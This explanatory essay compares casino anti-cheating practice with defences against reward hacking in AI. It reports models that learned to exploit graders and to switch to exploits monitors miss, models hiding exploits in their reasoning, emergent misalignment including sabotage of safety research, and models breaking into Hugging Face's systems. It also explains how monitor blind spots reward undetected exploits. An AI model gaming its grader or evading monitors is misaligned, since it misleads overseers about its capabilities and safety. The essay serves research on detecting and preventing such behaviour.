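*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of how penalising flagged behaviour can teach a model to exploit what the monitor misses. A small model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1 point, but a flaw in the reward adds 0.1 for any of four filler words. A monitor detects three of the four. Without a penalty for flagged words, the model learns to use both flagged and unflagged words. With the penalty, it consistently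 uses the one word that the monitor doesn't detect, because a correct answer with that word still earns 1.1 points.

The same pattern appeared in a model with 8 billion parameters that solved number puzzles by writing short programs. The monitor caught every instance of one kind of exploit and missed all others. After training with a penalty, the model never used that kind, but it used another in about 26% of runs. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

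Ward and colleagues chose settings where penalties fail in this way, so their results don't show how often it happens in practice. But Google described a similar problem from a real training run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which could have passed for a large improvement, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

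Even if developers don't train a model's reasoning directly, it may not reveal an exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* trained four open models on programming problems with an exploitable grader, and gave them no reward for hiding anything. In two of the models, the reasoning omitted or disguised nearly every exploit. In the other two, it did so for about 30%.

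### Gradient routing

The remedy that Ward and colleagues propose uses the monitor without letting it affect the reward. Ordinary training adjusts a neural network after each batch of runs, using a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each of the network's numbers. Gradient routing controls which parts of the network these changes reach. Ward and colleagues add two sets of neurons to an existing model, one to keep and one to delete later:

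1. If the monitor flags a run, training changes only the neurons that will be deleted.
2. If the monitor doesn't flag it, training changes both sets.
3. The neurons to keep also train on their own, usually on separate problems that can't be exploited.
4. After training, the developer deletes the other set.

Flagged exploits still earn their full reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to exploits the monitor misses. On the number puzzles, it used the flagged exploit in up to 38% of runs during training. Deleting the extra neurons cut exploits of every kind to nearly zero. The model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training, measured in a version it couldn't exploit.

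Exploits that the monitor couldn't detect also disappeared. In this experiment they had never become common, because the flagged exploit already earned full marks and other kinds would have earned no more. This can't explain every result, since in some of the toy examples the model used unflagged exploits throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the neurons to be deleted may learn something about exploitation in general, but they consider their evidence weak.

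With this method, a model that is free to exploit its environment may do so in every run and never practise the intended task. Deleting neurons can also remove useful skills, and models trained this way often did worse on the intended task than models trained with penalties. The RL experiments used only simple programs as monitors, so it is unclear how well the method would work with an LLM monitor.

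### When exploitation spreads to other behaviour

Learning to exploit a grader can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) reports that models which learned to exploit programming environments went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody had trained the models to do these things.

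The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's tests was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the environment is acceptable. The model still learned to exploit the grader, but its other behaviour didn't deteriorate in the same way. A plausible explanation is that models have learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat may also take on other traits of a cheat. Exploiting the environment wouldn't imply those traits if the model had been told it was allowed.

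In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment on the open 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests until it exploited the tests almost every time. Misalignment rose in the runs without an inoculation prompt, but stayed close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat in the runs with one.

They then tested whether a developer could achieve the same effect in advance, without changing the training prompts. They generated about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws, and trained the model on them before RL. The documents seemed to work, as the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own exploits.

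After RL, however, the model was more misaligned than one that had never seen the documents. On a combined score, four runs with the documents ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and five runs without them ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would have the four highest scores only once in 126 times. An inoculation prompt still helped, although one version worked unreliably on this model.

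Such documents did have an effect in another test, where Jose and Stastny used them to link reward hacking to judging acts by their consequences, an association the model didn't already have. After the model learned to cheat, it used that kind of moral reasoning much more often. They conclude that such documents can create a new association but may fail to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. A developer who only asked the model for its views would have had no warning of this.

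These results come from one model, and the documents contained very little text compared with the model's original training data. The evidence for inoculation prompting is also mixed. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Even when the prompt works, the model exploits the grader, so the developer still has to repair the environment.

Exploits can also spread from one model to another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* showed models example programs written by another model that had learned to exploit a grader. The examples came from different tasks, and the models that saw them had no such training. After seeing three examples from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited the grader in 51.5% of its own programs, and after ten it did so in 84.9%. GPT-5.5's rate stayed below 1%. On hard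 tasks, some exploits kept passing between models after the original exploiting model had left. Code review by a model reduced the number of exploits in the final programs, but separate reviewers sometimes also rejected genuine solutions.

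## How well do casino practices carry over to AI?

Most casino defences carry over fairly well when an evaluator only wants to measure a finished model. They work less well in training, because the score changes the model. Nobody appears to have compared the two fields systematically, so the verdicts in this table are judgements based on the evidence from each.

| Casino practice | When measuring a finished model | When training one |
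|---|---|---|
| Independent certification | Good for code, clocks and seeds, poor for LLM judges | Same, but each change to an environment calls for a new check |
| Comparing results with a known expectation | Partly, through held-out tests and physical limits | Partly |
| Watching behaviour as well as winnings | Very well | Well, as long as the findings don't feed into the reward |
| Changing the equipment | Well | Well, but the search for flaws starts again |
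| Excluding players | Easily | Poorly, except by going back to an earlier version |
| Tolerating small losses | Sometimes, if the evaluator publishes their size | Rarely |

### Certifying a grader

A gaming laboratory reads a machine's source code, tests its output and certifies one version of it. Much of this would work for graders. A laboratory could check that an environment's seeds are hard to guess, that its timer stops only after all the work has finished, and that a program that does nothing scores zero. Auditing tools such as BenchJack already do some of this automatically.

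Certification would cost more for AI, though. A manufacturer can sell thousands of copies of a certified slot machine, which spreads the cost of the review. A developer may train one model on hundreds of different environments and edit them whenever something goes wrong. If each review took two days, one reviewer would need more than two years to review 300 environments. Certifying the code that many environments share would save much of that work.

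LLM judges are harder to certify because they accept any text as input. A slot machine accepts only a bet and a button press, and its PAR sheet lists every possible result. Testers could certify how a judge handled a list of known tricks, but they couldn't guarantee that no other trick works.

### Held-out tests instead of known odds

A casino knows before anyone plays that a double-zero roulette wheel should keep 5.26% of the money bet on red. An evaluator who sees a model score 80% doesn't know whether honest work would have scored 80% or 50%, since the purpose of the test is to find that out. In some tests, though, the evaluator knows the honest score or a limit on it in advance. No kernel can run faster than the chip's physical limits allow, and an honest agent should score zero on an impossible task.

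Held-out tests are the best general substitute for a casino's known odds. A model that isn't exploiting flaws in the visible tasks should do about equally well on hidden tasks of the same difficulty, so the expected gap is zero even if the evaluator doesn't know the model's true skill. A large gap is suspicious, just as an unusually low hold (the share of bets the casino keeps) is suspicious in a casino.

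The gap is noisy too. If a model passes about 70% of 500 visible tasks and 500 hidden ones, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

An exploit that adds three points to a score would usually go unnoticed. It is better to grade the same answers with two different checks, as Helff and colleagues did when they renamed the trains in their puzzles. The exploit then shows up as 15 answers that pass one check and fail the other, and a person can read all 15.

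A held-out test only compares one grader with another. If both have the same flaw, as in some *EvilGenie* problems, the gap between their scores stays at zero however much the model exploits it. A casino, by contrast, calculates its expected hold from the rules of the game, without relying on any earlier measurement.

### Watching what the model does

Evaluators have better records than casinos. A camera can't show what a player is thinking or carrying in a bag, but an evaluator can log every command an agent runs and every file it opens. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, advises evaluators to review transcripts, close loopholes, put clear rules in the prompt, and agree on what agents may do in each benchmark.

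NIST defines cheating more broadly than a casino would. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if no rule prohibited it and the model couldn't have known that intent. By that standard, card counting would be cheating. The definition makes sense for measurement, because a clever shortcut spoils a score just as much as tampering does, but it would be a poor basis for blaming the model. NIST also points out that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that stick to the intended task.

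Developers can test their monitors much as casinos test dealers with undercover players. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Later that year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same to OpenAI's monitoring system. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

The casino's problem of mistaking lucky winners for cheats also carries over. Suppose a model makes a million attempts in training, and one in every 1,000 exploits a flaw in the environment. A monitor that catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts would flag 900 exploits and 9,990 honest attempts, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

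False alarms, however, do less harm to a developer than to a casino. A casino that detains a lawful player may face a lawsuit, while a developer who throws away 9,990 honest attempts loses 1% of the data. This still does some harm, because the discarded attempts may include the most original ones, such as a GPU program that legitimately skips zeros.

The bigger difference is that a casino doesn't train its players on what surveillance finds. Penalising an agent for the exploits a monitor catches can push it towards exploits the monitor misses, as in Google's accident with Gemini 4 Argon. A monitor is therefore more trustworthy if the developer uses it to find flaws in the environment and doesn't include its findings in the reward.

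### Repairing the environment

Repairs are easier for AI designers than for casinos. A casino with 40 flawed slot machines has to replace or update each one, while a designer can copy a corrected grader to every environment with almost no effort. But a model still in training will search the repaired environment for flaws too.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what happens when repairs and training alternate. They wrote 72 simulated sets of rules for areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. An open 30-billion-parameter model then proposed strategies, and a second model simulated the results and scored them. Each time a strategy exploited a loophole, the program added a written patch to the rules. Any later strategy that violated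 the patch earned no reward.

The prompts never asked for loopholes, but the trained model rediscovered those behind 61% of the real amendments. Without training, the same model found those behind 43% when given the growing list of patches. Patches tended to redirect the search towards subtler loopholes, and larger penalties slowed the search but didn't stop it.

The experiment probably exaggerates how long a model would keep attacking a repaired grader. It gave the model extra reward for beating the best score so far, which encouraged it to keep looking for something new. Many of the simulated rules also came from institutions, and such rules leave far more room for loopholes than a program that checks GPU code. When Zhong and colleagues repeatedly attacked and repaired KernelBench, none of the later attacks they tested succeeded.

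A model in training also makes far more attempts than a gambler can. Suppose a flaw turns up once in 100,000 tries. A blackjack player at 100 hands an hour would find it about once every 1,000 hours. A model that makes ten million attempts would find it about 100 times, and each success would make the next more likely. Every later copy of the model then starts with what training has reinforced, whereas a gambler has to teach the flaw to other people one at a time.

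Scale doesn't make every exploit inevitable. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a pattern received at least 234 undeserved rewards before it took hold, so 100 chance discoveries might not be enough. Designers can also use scale themselves by running thousands of automated attackers against an environment before training begins, whereas a casino can't find out what a crowd of players will try until it opens.

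### Barring a player and penalising a model

When a casino bars a card counter, the remaining players get no better at hiding what they do. Penalising a model is different because the same model stays in training and changes its behaviour, and it may learn to hide what it does. One natural response is to discard the attempts that a monitor flags instead of penalising them, so that the model learns nothing from them.

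A simple example suggests that this helps less than one might hope. Suppose a model solves 20% of its problems honestly and fails 76%. In 2% of attempts it uses an exploit that the monitor always catches, and in another 2% it uses one that the monitor always misses. A success earns 1 point, a failure 0 and a penalised attempt −1. Training reinforces each attempt according to how far its reward lies above the average:

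| Policy towards flagged attempts | Push on the exploit the monitor catches | Push on the exploit it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | +0.76 | +0.76 |
| Penalise | −1.20 | +0.80 |
| Discard | None | +0.78 |

Discarding flagged attempts keeps the caught exploit from being rewarded but doesn't actively train the model to avoid it. In all three cases, the exploit that the monitor misses gets almost the same reinforcement, so it can still spread.

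Going back to an earlier version of the model is closer to barring a player, because the version that learned the exploit is no longer used. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes a developer that notices severe reward hacking, fixes the grader responsible and restarts training from a point before the problem began. In the alternative Apollo describes, the developer keeps the version that learned the exploit and trains it on new data meant to overwrite the behaviour.

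Apollo warns that a long series of such individually reasonable reactions can end up selecting for models that merely look good. Suppose half of all training runs pick up a serious exploit, the developer's checks catch 80% of these, and the developer restarts training until the checks find nothing. One in six of the models that pass will still have an exploit. That is much better than one in two, but the developer will have no evidence of a problem in any of them.

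An evaluator can easily exclude attempts in which a model cheats, but then has to decide how to count those tasks. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 25, its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure and 71% if the evaluator drops the 15 tasks. Neither figure is clearly right, because the model might have solved some of the 15 honestly. METR had the same difficulty when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

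### Can a penalty deter a model?

Laws against cheating work partly because people imagine being caught. The prospect of being caught might also influence a model that has learned to consider what its grader rewards. In the OpenAI and Apollo experiments, a late version of o3 was far more likely to keep a promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But if a model behaves well because it expects to be checked, it may behave differently when it doesn't expect that.

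Stern instructions also reduced cheating in Dreadnode's audit, but the models may have just been following instructions, much as a casino customer respects the house rules, rather than being deterred by the prospect of punishment.

A penalty during training works differently from a threat. Someone who thinks about cheating a casino has to guess the chance of getting caught. Training in effect measures that chance, separately for each exploit. In the example above, an exploit that the monitor catches with probability *p* has an average reward of

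(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*.

The model's overall average is about 0.2, so training discourages the exploit only if *p* is above roughly 40%. A monitor that catches half the uses of every exploit would discourage all of them. If it instead always caught half the kinds of exploit and never caught the others, its overall detection rate would be the same as long as all kinds were equally common, but training would still reinforce the kinds it missed. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the model would never incur it for those exploits.

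Penalties could therefore work better than the failures with Gemini and the toy models suggest, if the monitor's misses are truly random. Choosing unpredictably among several kinds of check could bring them closer to random. Making them fully random would be hard, because an LLM monitor's mistakes depend on what the model writes, and training can change what the model writes.

### Who loses from an exploit?

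A casino that tolerates card counters loses its own money to them and can compare that loss with the cost of a fix. An AI developer may gain from an exploit, because an inflated score makes its model look better. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks used to test them. A developer that closes such a loophole only for its own model will look worse relative to competitors that leave it open.

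Developers lose from reward hacking too, because it annoys customers and wastes computing time on reinforcing useless tricks. Apollo Research accepts that developers already have clear reasons to look for reward hacking that holds back a model's capabilities, and that they know their own systems better than outsiders do. But it expects developers to put much less effort into problems that don't hurt the product. The conflict of interest is therefore probably greatest for published scores and for exploits too subtle for customers to notice.

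Tolerating a small flaw can be reasonable in a fixed benchmark. If an exploit is available on 1% of the tasks, it can add at most one percentage point to the score, and the evaluator can report that limit. In training, a model that exploits the same flaw could learn a habit that it carries over to other tasks, as happened in Anthropic's study of emergent misalignment. This differs from a casino, where losing money to one card counter doesn't make the other customers start counting.

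### Outside inspection

Outside inspectors help decide whether a casino's games are fair. Outside inspection of AI is newer, and the inspectors usually can't stop anything.

| Inspector | Who pays | What the inspector can see | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming laboratory, with Nevada's regulator | Manufacturer or casino pays the laboratory | Source code and working machines | The regulator, before the machine reaches the casino floor |
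| METR at Anthropic | METR raises its own funds | At first an internal report, later much of what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Anthropic |
| Apollo's proposed assessments | Apollo doesn't specify | Early versions of the model, training data or records of decisions | The developer |
| CAISI | US government | Transcripts of its own evaluations | Nobody, since its guidance is advisory |
| European Commission | Public funds | Documents and the model itself | The Commission |

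METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of access can vary. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

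Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much broader access for a METR team. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess and shouldn't depend on them financially or operationally. The METR team has six members, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). They have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

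Anthropic can still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. A reader has to trust METR's judgement on those points, much as a gambler trusts a laboratory that has read secret source code, although the gambler can at least read the standard the laboratory applied.

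A gaming laboratory depends on its clients for fees. METR has its own funding, with about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, but depends on companies for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the result of a pilot with several AI companies, says its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". This reliance affected which redactions METR challenged, and in some cases METR refrained from making an unflattering claim.

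METR does publish criticism, though. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion. When METR reviewed the corresponding section of the August 2026 report, it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

These reviews covered the risks from a company's models, and none certified individual graders. Apollo Research proposes something closer to a gaming laboratory's work. Outsiders could test versions of a model saved during training, inspect the data and environments that trained it, or review a log of what the developer noticed and how it responded. Apollo's main reason is that a model might reveal bad goals partway through training and hide them by the end. The decline in o3's visible metagaming before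 its release makes this plausible.

A gaming laboratory has no such reason to visit the factory, because the approved program in a slot machine stays the same.

Developers have good reasons to be careful about which inspectors they let in. A training dataset is valuable only in bulk, so an inspector could study it on the developer's own computers with strict limits on copying. But a new training method may fit in a few sentences that an inspector could remember, so limits on copying wouldn't protect it. Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements for that case and notes that financial auditors routinely handle similar secrets. It suggests starting with old training runs or with tests that the developer runs itself. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in developers accepting the idea.

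Some AI tests also require computing infrastructure that few outside the major laboratories have. In one such case, OpenAI had assessors review its methods and evidence instead of repeating the experiments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a more independent option in which assessors choose and apply their own methods. A gaming laboratory both reviews the evidence and runs its own tests, because it has the whole machine to test.

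A deeper objection is that AI has no agreed standard to inspect against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. This argument is strong for the risk of losing control of AI but weaker for graders, because an inspector can already check whether an empty submission scores full marks or a seed repeats after a restart. A standard for environments could therefore come well before one for model safety. CAISI has made a start with a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov.

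The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand technical documents, order corrections and have a model withdrawn (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

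Fines under the EU AI Act can deter companies, even if they don't deter the companies' models. But enforcement depends on regulators finding out what happened. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the law, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Commission now has channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

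Casino regulators can also act on a much smaller fault. If the mechanism that selects a game's results fails, AGCO requires every terminal that relies on it in Ontario's charitable gaming centres to stay out of play until the mechanism is fixed. No comparable rule seems to require AI developers to suspend training or withdraw a published score when a grader turns out to be broken.
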